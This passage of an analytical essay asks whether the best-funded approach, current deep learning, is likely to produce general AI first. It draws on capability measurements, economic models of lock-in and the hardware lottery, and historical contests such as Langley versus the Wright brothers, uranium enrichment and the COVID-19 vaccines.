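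METR uses tasks that are closer to a day's work. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. METR later corrected its method, reducing the values for recent models by up to 20%. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

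Most employers also expect a success rate well above 50%. If a project had ten stages of 16 hours, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the whole project would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A system could do far better if it detected its mistakes and tried again.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention more recent achievements in *From AGI to ASI*. AI systems have produced a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI, which released the manuscripts, acknowledges that the rest could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths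 papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

They also argue from trends. The computing power that a given sum buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms achieve the same results with about a third of the computing power each year. Multiplied together, these make *effective compute* grow about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. This growth bears on the difference between viable and practicable. Suppose general AI needs a million times today's effective compute. At tenfold a year, it would be within reach in six years. If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms alone would give about 4.5-fold a year, and it would take a little over nine years.

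That calculation estimates how much computing power people might have, but not how much general AI needs. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, each tenfold increase brings only one more step. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind and so have some reason for optimism, think the present paradigm could continue without serious obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but could equally well reach its natural limits by then.

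The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to review, similarly considers it plausible that progress will slow down, continue or accelerate sharply before 2030. It also describes AI abilities in early 2026 as "jagged". Systems that could answer expert-level science questions still had trouble counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Some of these weaknesses may already be out of date, but the pattern is a reason not to infer general ability from the hardest thing a system can do.

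Reinforcement learning works best in areas like mathematics, programming and games, where somebody can check the answers, often automatically. But much paid work involves decisions that nobody can quickly score, such as whom to hire or whether a company should enter a new market. If current deep learning is going to stall, this kind of work is a likely place for it to happen, and the results of 2026 would look much the same whether or not a stall was coming.

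Suppose the results of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening if current deep learning is practicable, and a 50% chance if it will eventually stall on work that nobody can easily check. Someone who started at 50% that it is practicable should move to about 64%. In the example with 90, 9 and 1 units, where the rivals' approaches are certain to work, that would give the leader a 58% chance of being first. If the same person thought a stalling approach had only a 10% chance of getting this far, they should move from 50% to 90% instead. These odds are invented, but they show how two people can accept every score and still differ widely, because they disagree about how far an approach could get before it failed.

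### Whether added methods vindicate the approach or replace it

The systems behind these results differ from the language models of 2020 in more than size. They are also trained with reinforcement learning, reason at length before answering, and use tools. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although more computing power for that training still helps.

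Whether this counts as success depends on the original claim. A system that needed reinforcement learning would not fit the prediction that bigger text predictors would be enough with nothing added, but it would fit the prediction that large networks trained by gradient descent would be enough, because reinforcement learning adjusts the same connections in the same gradual way. The AAAI respondents who doubted scaling and the forecasters who backed deep learning could therefore both turn out to be right.

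Tools are harder to judge, but one way is to imagine removing each part of the system in turn. A language model without its proof checker can still write proofs, though some will be wrong and nobody will know which. The checker has nothing to check without the language model, so the model contributes more than the checker.

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a borderline case. The 37-point difference suggests that the network has trouble keeping track of a long task by itself, and that ordinary software can compensate. If the same software also helps with law, medicine and accounting, it counts as part of the achievement, because it is just a component of a general system. But if engineers have to write a new version for each kind of work, they are supplying some of the generality themselves.

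In practice, the resource argument depends on whether the leader's money, chips and staff can supply the missing part. They can easily supply a proof checker or a memory system, but they would be less useful if the missing part were a detailed scan of a human brain.

A forecaster could define failure for current deep learning now, so that supporters and critics can't change the definition later. Deep learning would have failed if the first general AI acquired most of its abilities by some method other than gradient descent, or if something other than a trained network made its main decisions. By that standard, a half-symbolic system of the kind most AAAI respondents expected could still count as a success for deep learning if the symbolic half checked the network's decisions.

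## Why resources gather on one approach, and whether that is evidence for it

Someone who finds the test results inconclusive might instead judge current deep learning by its budget, reasoning that it probably works because well-informed companies have bet hundreds of billions of dollars on it. This reasoning treats resources as evidence that the approach works, whereas in premise 2 they are a cause of success, because they pay for chips, staff and experiments.

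### Cause and evidence

Suppose a billionaire picks an approach by rolling dice and gives it $10 billion. The money buys as many chips as a careful investor's would, so if the approach is viable, it is more likely to be first. But because the choice was random, the funding is not evidence that the approach is viable.

The resource argument needs only the causal effect of resources, so premise 2 would be just as true if budgets had been assigned at random. Premise 3, that the best-resourced approach is viable, does need evidence, but that evidence can come from what the systems can do.

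Budgets can add to that evidence only if investors know something that we don't. In the last invented example, the results of 2026 raised the chance that current deep learning is practicable from 50% to 64%. If investors invested because of those same results, their investment adds no further evidence. Someone who treated it as separate evidence of equal strength would count the results twice and raise the chance to 76%.

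Investors who have seen unreleased models have extra information about the approach. But when people invest because others have, ten of them are hardly better evidence than one. Many investors may not be betting on general AI at all, since a chatbot could make a lot of money without leading to it.

### How an early lead grows

Resources can also pile up on one approach because it was slightly ahead at the start. The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled how this happens. The published version is Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive one at a time, and each must choose technology A or technology B for good. Everyone starts with a preference, but both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them:

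value of A = a + r × (number of people who have chosen A)

value of B = b + r × (number of people who have chosen B)

Someone who prefers technology A will still choose technology B if B's lead in adopters is greater than (a − b) / r. Here a and b are what A and B would be worth to that person if nobody else had adopted them, and r is the value that each earlier adopter adds.

Suppose half the newcomers value A 3.5 points more than B, the other half value B 3.5 points more than A, and r is 1. As long as neither technology is more than three adopters ahead, people follow their own preferences, and the lead goes up or down at random. Once A is four ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so A gets every newcomer from then on. Arthur calls this *lock-in*. Each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning this way. If the first two people happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 75%.

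Research methods can gain from adoption too, since each group that uses one leaves behind code, trained people and known tricks. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, describe a feedback loop of this kind in AI. Once deep learning had suitable chips, it attracted investment. That investment paid for more data and computing infrastructure, which strengthened deep learning's position further.

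Lock-in can favour the worse technology. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, discuss an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 points from technology A and 4 from technology B. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after, although B would have been worth more than A once it had more than thirty adopters.

Liebowitz and Margolis reply that anyone who knows this can make money by owning B and paying people to adopt it early. With 100 adopters, the owner of B could spend up to 2,090 points on such payments, and the owner of A only 1,450. They also point out that early leads don't always last. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines, which could record for longer, outsold it within months of their arrival in 1977.

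Their reply works only if somebody knows that B will be better. They accept that people can get stuck with an option that nobody could have recognised as worse, but they don't count this as a failure of the market. General AI is this kind of case, because nobody knows which approaches can produce it. So the favourite's size could be mostly luck even if every investor acted sensibly.

Lock-in is not inevitable in Arthur's model either. Both technologies can survive if their gains from adoption eventually run out at different levels. An AI approach that stopped improving with use could lose its dominance in the same way.

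### Chips, products and careers

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced the phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning benefited from graphics chips developed for video games.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same thing could happen among language models. If manufacturers design their chips for transformers, researchers may neglect text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it piece by piece. But text diffusion also uses neural networks, so this would affect which kind of deep learning produces general AI first, not the chance that deep learning as a whole does.

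Researchers can influence hardware as well. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to make those chips. But it acknowledges that the dominant approach affects which new tools people develop. Researchers may therefore have to show that a less common approach works using chips designed for the dominant one.

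The winner's advantage is more real than the word "lottery" suggests. An approach that runs well on cheap, plentiful chips costs less to pursue, so it is more likely to be feasible. It may not be the best way to build an intelligent machine, but the resource argument is about which approach will produce one first.

Products also attract resources. A company that can sell a better chatbot this year has a reason to work on chatbots rather than something that might take fifteen years. Klinger and colleagues discuss several economic models of this problem. In Bryan and Lemus's model, firms race towards the discoveries that pay off soonest, even when others would be worth more in the long run. In Acemoglu's model, researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, even if society would benefit from continued work on an alternative.

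Shared benchmarks can make this worse. Suppose language models score 90% on a popular test, and a student spends two years raising a new method's score from 20% to 40%. The student may have discovered something important but will probably have trouble publishing it. Other students will notice and learn the methods that lead to papers and jobs. A company that later wants to try the new method will find few people to hire.

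All these pressures would concentrate resources on deep learning even if it could never produce general AI.

### Measurements of narrowing

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research had become less varied. They collected 1.84 million papers posted on a public archive by August 2020, picked out those about AI, and used an algorithm to identify topics from words that tended to occur together in the summaries. The algorithm found 750 topics, and they dropped those that were too generic or hard to interpret.

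They then measured diversity in three ways: how evenly the papers are spread over the topics, how different the topics are from each other, and a combination of the two. Evenness and the combined measure rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The trend in how different the topics are depended on how they defined the distance between topics. So by 2020, variety had mostly stopped growing, but there was no clear sign of a large fall.

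Companies seemed to have narrower interests than other organisations. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly compared samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, all from after 2015, and found that the company papers were less diverse on every measure.

The result is weaker after adjusting for how much each organisation publishes. The comparison covered 188 organisations between 2018 and 2020, using 18 versions of the calculation. Companies were narrower in 15 of these, but judging by the t-values, the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five. Some of the narrowest organisations were leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, although those individual estimates are very uncertain.

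A bigger problem is that papers on different topics can use the same approach. A paper on recommending films and one on reading brain scans count as different topics even if both use the same kind of neural network. Topics could therefore become more varied while methods became more alike. The changing mix of topics is more informative. Computer vision and language, where deep learning has done well, grew quickly, while topics associated with symbolic methods became less prominent.

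The data also end more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how chatbots affected the field. Even a sharp narrowing of research wouldn't show why it happened. Researchers might have moved into deep learning because of early luck and good career prospects, or because it worked better than anything else.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for the second explanation is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computing power have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. Building in what people know about a problem helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computing power keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, keep improving.

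He gives several examples. In chess, Deep Blue won through search in 1997, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

If Sutton is right, money may go to deep learning because deep learning can make good use of it. In the models of the race, an approach that keeps improving with more computing power has a high returns exponent, so an extra billion dollars raises its chances of coming first by more. Investors who look for such approaches will tend to widen the lead of any that really are good at turning money into progress.

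But in some of Sutton's own examples, most researchers backed the method that lost. In computer chess, the majority had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game, and early Go researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search. In both cases, a better test than counting researchers would have been to ask which method improved most with more computing power. Today the two tests favor the same approach, because the most popular one also makes heavy use of computing power.

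Sutton also doesn't say how many methods improved with more computing power for a while and then stopped. Bennett (2025), in _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, accepts that scale will eventually work but complains that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". Bennett's main objection is that today's large models need far too much data and energy, and perform badly in situations with few examples.

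Bennett also notes that search tends to run one step at a time, which is a poor fit for current chips, whereas neural networks can spread their calculations over thousands of processors. Some of deep learning's advantage over search may therefore come from the hardware lottery.

Sutton himself now doubts language models. According to host Dwarkesh Patel's summary in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he thinks language models can't learn on the job, so however large they become, they will need a new architecture that lets them learn continually. This view is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*, which recommends methods that learn for themselves but never claims that text is the best thing to learn from. The essay could even count against language models, because training them on text that people wrote is a way of supplying them with human knowledge, and Sutton expects progress from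 human knowledge to level off. But nobody wrote that knowledge into the networks by hand, and reinforcement learning now lets them go beyond the text.

In another episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he expects language models to reach general AI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's ideas. If so, the best-resourced approach would produce general AI first, even though Sutton could be right that his approach is better.

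### What lock-in does to the argument

If the favoured approach is viable, lock-in makes it more likely to produce general AI first, because its lead keeps growing and its rivals run short of money and people. But lock-in also makes popularity weaker evidence of viability, because the approach may have become popular by luck.

Suppose that any given approach has a 20% chance of being viable, and that where lock-in is weak and investors are well informed, a viable approach is four times as likely to become the favourite as a non-viable one. Learning that an approach is the favourite then raises its chance of being viable from 20% to 50%. Where lock-in is strong, luck alone decides which approach becomes the favourite, so the chance stays at 20%. In this example, though, the favourite gets 90% of all resources under strong lock-in and only 60% under weak lock-in.

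If the rivals are certain to be viable, all approaches are equally easy and the returns exponent is 1, the favourite's chance of being first is its chance of being viable multiplied by its share of the resources:

| Evidence that the favourite is viable (invented numbers) | Weak lock-in | Strong lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Only its popularity | 50% × 60% = 30% | 20% × 90% = 18% |
| Direct evidence, which puts the chance at 80% | 80% × 60% = 48% | 80% × 90% = 72% |

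Lock-in hurts the favourite in the first row and helps it in the second. Someone who already has good evidence that deep learning can produce general AI should therefore see signs of lock-in as support for the resource argument, but someone whose main evidence is the size of the budgets should find them worrying.

The best numbers from each column, 50% for viability and 90% of the resources, should not be combined to give 45%. Doing so treats deep learning's lead both as evidence that it will work, because informed people chose it, and as self-reinforcing, so that nobody will catch up. The more the lead reinforces itself, the less it reflects informed choice, and the weaker it is as evidence that deep learning will work.

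Unpopularity is likewise only weak evidence against an approach. Klinger and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who is encouraged by the history of backpropagation, the procedure deep learning uses to work out how to adjust a network's connections. For decades it was elegant mathematics with little practical use, until faster computers and better engineering made it work. Tenenbaum hopes the same will happen with his own research, though in 2017 he thought it might take another couple of decades.

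### Whether language models crowd out the alternatives

Emily Bender and others warned in a 2021 paper, cited by Klinger and colleagues, that the focus on ever larger language models leads researchers to "pour effort away from directions requiring less resources". If that is right, and language models turn out not to be a viable route to general AI, general AI will arrive later than it could have. If they are viable, the extra effort makes them more likely to produce it first.

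But people with other ideas now raise large sums too. AMI Labs and Ineffable have done so, and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Sutskever calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026. Investors might not have backed these companies on this scale if language models hadn't made AI look so profitable.

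The complaint and the reply can both be true. Suppose alternatives once received 5 of the 10 units spent on AI research, and now receive 10 of 100. Their resources have doubled, so if the returns exponent is 1 and at least some of them are viable, they should succeed sooner. But if every approach is viable and equally easy, their chance of being first has fallen from 50% to 10%.

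## What past contests between approaches show

Made-up budgets can show how the resource argument works, but to learn how often the best-resourced approach wins in practice, we need finished contests in which people pursued one goal by several methods with unequal resources. We can also use these contests to check premise 4, by comparing the approach that led at the start with the one that led at the end.

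### Logic programs and neural networks

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. According to its own statement, *Aim of the Project*, the central job of future computers would be to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The project therefore chose logic programming, in which a program is a set of facts and rules from which the computer derives answers. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and had a staff of around 100 young engineers (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*).

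The American defence research agency DARPA responded with its own ten-year programme, Strategic Computing. It cost just over $1 billion, and most people consider it a failure, according to Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004). Only part of the money went to symbolic AI, including the rule-based "expert systems" that companies were then buying. The programme also paid for new kinds of chip, computer designs and robotic vehicles, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. Even so, neural networks had nothing like this support in the early 1980s.

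In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards, in an annual image recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right answer for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the nearest rival. Most rivals learned from features people had designed by hand, so the contest did not directly compare neural networks with the expert systems of the 1980s. Some neural network research was also well resourced by then. Google had used 16,000 processor cores to train a network earlier that year.

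Hand-written rules never came close to recognising ordinary photographs at a cost anyone would pay. The Japanese engineers built much of what they planned, including five parallel computer models, one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, object to judging the project by its lack of commercial results, because its aim was basic research that would also benefit other countries. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the project, but it does not justify the decision to rely on logic.

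More money in 1982 might not have helped neural networks much, because they needed fast graphics chips and millions of labelled pictures that didn't exist yet. Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, suggests that Strategic Computing had mixed results for a similar reason: it was too early for many of its goals. A forecaster in 1985 who expected the best-resourced approach to win at image recognition would have been wrong, but neural networks didn't win until 27 years later.

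### Langley and the Wright brothers

In 1898 the US War Department gave Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build an aeroplane that could carry a person. He spent about $70,000 in total, including money from the Smithsonian. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Ohio, spent roughly $1,000. Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights made their first powered flight.

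Langley had already flown small steam-powered models without a pilot, and his plan was largely to build a bigger one with a better engine. His engine produced about 52 horsepower and the Wrights' about 12. The Wrights thought the main difficulty was controlling an aircraft in the air. They worked on this with gliders and tested wing shapes in a small wind tunnel. These experiments were cheap, so Langley's 70-fold advantage in money did little to help him with control, which decided the contest.

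It is hard to say whether Langley's design was hopeless or only behind the Wrights'. In 1914 another aviator, Glenn Curtiss, made a few short flights off the water in Langley's machine, but he had altered it, and the Wrights' supporters argued that it flew because of the alterations. Langley's work also helped his rivals a little. When Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian in 1899 for reading material on flight, it sent him several pamphlets, including one by Langley.

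### Enriching uranium

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed uranium with far more of the rare form uranium-235 than the 0.7% found in nature. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, compared five possible methods to horses running neck and neck. Two of them made plutonium instead. The other three enriched uranium:

- A *centrifuge* spins uranium gas very fast, so that the heavier atoms drift outwards.
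- *Gaseous diffusion* pushes the gas through barriers with tiny holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often.
- *Electromagnetic separation* bends beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets, and the lighter atoms bend more.

In November 1942 the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge, because its motors and bearings kept failing and a full plant would have needed many thousands of machines. They built huge plants for the other two methods. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World*, puts costs through the end of 1945 at $512 million for gaseous diffusion and $478 million for the electromagnetic plant.

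In June 1944 the project added a cheap fourth method, thermal diffusion, which uses heat to separate the atoms in a liquid. The Navy had been developing it separately, and the project's plant cost $16 million. In 1945 the three plants worked in series. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. Neither model of a race allows for this outcome, in which no single method won, because both assume that rivals keep competing.

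The centrifuge eventually replaced gaseous diffusion. In the 1950s a Soviet team that included captured German and Austrian engineers built a much better one. Modern centrifuges need about a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion does, and the last large diffusion plants in France and the United States closed in 2012 and 2013. The abandoned method was therefore workable all along, but it probably could not have been made practical by 1945, so Conant and his colleagues may well have been right to drop it.

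### Vaccines in 2020

A vaccine *platform* is a general method that manufacturers can adapt to a new virus. Some companies used protein vaccines against COVID-19, which contain a piece of the virus. Others used mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making that piece. Still others used viral vectors, in which a harmless virus carries the instructions. No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine before 2020.

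The US government announced its awards to the companies as it made them, so one can add up the support for each platform on any date:

| Platform | Awards announced by 31 July 2020 | Awards announced by 11 August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein (Novavax, Sanofi–GSK) | $3.7 billion | $3.7 billion |
| mRNA (Moderna, Pfizer–BioNTech) | $2.9 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Viral vector (AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson) | $1.7 billion | $2.7 billion |

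On 31 July protein vaccines had the most funding, and Sanofi and GSK had the largest single award. Eleven days later mRNA was ahead, because the government had ordered 100 million doses from Moderna. These funding totals leave out money from other governments and from the companies themselves. They also mix research grants with advance orders, and Pfizer's whole award was an order that depended on authorisation.

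Russia and China started using vaccines that summer, before anyone had finished a large trial. If the race ended with the first authorisation based on a completed large trial, Pfizer and BioNTech won on 2 December 2020, when Britain authorised their mRNA vaccine. AstraZeneca's viral vector vaccine followed four weeks later, Novavax's protein vaccine after a year, and Sanofi and GSK's after almost two. All three platforms worked. mRNA's advantage was that scientists could design a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. That made it the easier approach in Model 1's terms, and with budgets this similar, ease could decide the race.

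### The four contests side by side

| Goal | Approaches | Resources at an early date | Resources at the finish | First | The losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that perceive and reason (finish: image recognition, 2012) | Symbolic AI, neural networks | 1980s: symbolic AI far ahead, with $417 million for the Japanese project alone | 2012: symbolic AI had lost its big programmes; neural networks were attracting companies | Neural networks | Probably never practicable for photographs |
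| Powered flight with a pilot (1903) | Langley's enlarged model, the Wrights' controlled glider with an engine | 1898: $50,000 for Langley; the Wrights had not begun | About $70,000 against $1,000 | The Wrights | Disputed |
| Enriched uranium for a bomb (1945) | Centrifuge, gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic, thermal diffusion | Spring 1942: no clear leader | $512 million for gaseous diffusion, $478 million for electromagnetic, $16 million for thermal | Three methods together | The centrifuge was slower, but later the best |
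| A tested COVID-19 vaccine (December 2020) | Protein, mRNA, viral vector | 31 July 2020: protein ahead | 11 August 2020, the last count before the finish: mRNA ahead | mRNA | Slower |

Three of the contests had a clear early leader, and all three leaders lost. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against the resource argument.

### Why upsets are easy to find

People retell the story of Langley because he had $70,000 and still lost to the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop. If he had flown first, few people would cite the contest. Suppose the best-resourced approach wins 80 contests out of 100, and writers retell 60% of the upsets but only 10% of the expected results. They would then retell 12 upsets and 8 wins by the favourite, and someone who learned about contests from these stories would think the favourite usually loses.

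The favourite won in one contest that hardly anyone retells. Strategic Computing supported chips made of gallium arsenide, which promised higher speeds than silicon. But silicon had far more money and factories behind it, and it stayed the standard material for computer chips.

Comparing Langley only with the Wrights is also misleading because many other people with little money were trying to fly, and most of them failed and are now obscure. Picking out the one that succeeded makes a small budget look like an advantage. Langley could have lost even if each poorly funded experimenter had only a tiny chance of success, just as the favourite with 20 units of resources in the earlier example usually lost to one of its eighty small rivals.

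So four well-known cases can show how a favourite loses, but not how often. Estimating how often would take a systematic study that listed contests before anyone knew the results, and no such list seems to exist for rival approaches to one goal.

The nearest large study is about teams. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each one by what later work cited:

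disruption = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n₁ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, n₂ is the number that cite both, and n₃ is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that people cite the paper instead of its sources. A score near −1 means that people cite it together with its sources, as an addition to them.

Smaller teams had higher scores. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so unusual people's preference for small groups doesn't fully explain it. Large teams tended to build on recent and popular work, and others noticed their results sooner. Small teams drew on older and less popular ideas, and their work took longer to succeed, if it ever did.

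This is some reason to expect that a replacement for the leading approach would start in a small group. But the resource argument is about whole approaches, and a well-resourced approach contains many small teams, such as the eight people at Google who wrote the transformer paper. A high score also doesn't mean that a group got anywhere first, and the study leaves out small teams that failed and published nothing. If general AI needs a series of developments rather than one disruption, the same result favours large teams.

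### The leader now and the leader at the finish

The vaccine awards show how quickly the lead in resources can change. Someone applying the resource argument on 31 July would have picked protein vaccines, but eleven days later they would have correctly picked mRNA.

The chance that today's leader wins therefore depends on how long the contest lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that the best-resourced approach has a 3% chance each year of permanently losing its lead. Suppose also that whichever approach leads when general AI arrives has an 80% chance of being first, and that a former leader has a 10% chance. If general AI arrives in five years, today's leader has an 86% chance of still leading, which gives it about a 70% chance of being first. If general AI arrives in thirty years, those figures fall to 40% and 38%. The argument for planning around today's leader is much weaker when general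 AI is decades away, even if more resources always help.

Counting resources at or near the end of a contest makes the argument look better than it is, because by then people have seen which approach is winning and put the most money into it. After the vaccine trials succeeded, the US government ordered another 100 million doses each from Moderna and Pfizer. Investors invested heavily in neural networks after AlexNet.

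Langley's case is different because he had the most resources at both the start and the finish, as premise 4 requires. He lost because money didn't help much with control in the air (premise 2), and perhaps because his design wasn't viable (premise 3).

### Rich organisations can change approach

An organisation can win a contest even if the approach it first backed loses. The Manhattan Project paid for every enrichment method that contributed to the bomb, so it didn't need to know in advance which one would work. DARPA funded neural networks as well as expert systems. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) describes four lines of machine learning research that the agency supported, including neural network technology. Pfizer, an established drug company, joined the mRNA race in March 2020 by partnering with the much smaller BioNTech.

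This distinction matters for AI because the best-resourced organisations are likely to stay rich however language models turn out. A prediction that Google or OpenAI will build the first general AI could therefore be safe even if a prediction about its design is not. How safe it is depends on how fast these organisations can switch to a different approach.

Google and Facebook moved quickly after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Google bought the company founded by AlexNet's three creators about half a year later, in March 2013, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun to run a new AI laboratory that December.

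The transformer took longer. Google researchers published it in June 2017, OpenAI released its first GPT model a year later, and Google released its own transformer language model, BERT, in October 2018. But DeepMind, which Google owned, had built its reputation on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI, rather than Google, turned transformers into a popular product, as *Transformer* recounts. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023 and released its Gemini models that December, about a year after ChatGPT and six and a half years after its researchers published the design. An organisation with the right invention, plenty of chips and excellent researchers can still be slow if it is committed to something else.

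Reasoning models spread much faster. These are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. On 19 December, Willison (2024) summarised an essay by Arvind Narayanan and colleagues in *Is AI progress slowing down?* and reported that the main story in AI had changed from larger models to more computation per answer. The main competitors followed OpenAI within about five months. Google released a reasoning model on the day of Willison's report, the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 and Anthropic in February.

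The move to reasoning models seems to have been worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of its four measures of AI ability, and attributes the acceleration to these models.

However, reasoning models were a smaller change than the transformer, which was itself a smaller change than leaving deep learning would be. A company could turn an existing language model into a reasoning model. It had to train a transformer from scratch, but could use the chips and software it already used for other neural networks. A new approach that needs brain scans or unusual chips could take far longer, so five months is better evidence about additions to language models than about their replacement.

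All of these delays are also counted from a public success. Neural networks had existed since the 1950s, but companies didn't want them for half a century, and then took half a year to buy them.

### How much time a new approach would buy

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that general AI could come soon even if language models can never achieve it. He thinks the timing depends on how different the new approach must be from language models.

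He compares AI methods to a family tree. Two of today's chatbots share a recent ancestor, while a chatbot and a very different kind of neural network share only a distant one. Sceptics disagree about how far back the split has to be. LeCun rejects only language models, so in his view the field went wrong no earlier than the transformer. Gary Marcus thinks deep learning itself needs something added.

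Alexander bases his forecasts on Lindy's Law, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defends as the default in conditions of true ignorance, when we have no idea what keeps a process going. If we have no reason to think that we are near the beginning or the end of a gap between advances, and T years of it have passed, then:

chance that the gap ends within x years = x / (T + x)

For the nine years since the transformer, this gives a 25% chance after three years and 50% after nine, as Alexander says. But his conclusion depends on where the split is. If general AI needed an advance as large as networks with several layers, which he dates to 1967, T would be 59 years. The chance would then be 14% after ten years and would reach 25% only after about twenty. A sceptic who thinks the field went wrong that early can accept Alexander's method and still expect a long wait.

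He considers such an early mistake unlikely, because the human brain is a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. But although the brain shows that some network of neurons can be intelligent, it doesn't show that training by gradient descent can produce such a network.

Alexander also says that the leading companies won't risk or need a new approach while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stopped, he says, they would try the proposals they already knew about, and progress would resume at the same point and speed. He therefore recommends extrapolating from language models even if they will never become general AI.

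An Astral Codex Ten reader gives an example of why a company might not switch approaches while its current one keeps improving. Some critics want a model that keeps learning after release. The reader argues that a company that trains a new model every few months has little reason to build one, because customers would lose whatever their copy had learned each time they upgraded. Another reader expects companies to find such models far more attractive if their present methods stop improving.

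The leading companies seem less single-minded than Alexander suggests. According to Transformer, OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that general AI still needs one or two big ideas. This openness makes a quick switch more likely, since the companies will have staff who know the alternatives.

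The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a good replacement will be among the existing proposals. Laboratories could adopt neural networks within months after 2012 because researchers had already spent decades making them work. If language models stall in 2030 and the best alternative is only as developed as neural networks were in 1985, no number of data centres will make it work in a few months. Existing chips may also suit the replacement badly, which would be another case of the hardware lottery.

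If Alexander is right, though, the resource argument has a problem, because organisations would move their chips and staff from the old approach to the new one almost at once. The richest organisations would still produce general AI first, and no later, but they would do it with a different approach from the one that has the most resources today.

### A small group with few chips

Steven Byrnes expects a sharper break, arguing in *Foom & Doom 1* that the brain-like method he favours will need neither the chips nor the staff of a large laboratory. He guesses that training it will take a thousandth of the computing power that language models used in 2022. He also thinks that once such a method does anything impressive at all, it will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach *superintelligence*, AI that is far better than people at essentially everything. *AI 2027*, a well-known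 scenario based on language models, assumes the same progress will take millions of person-years.

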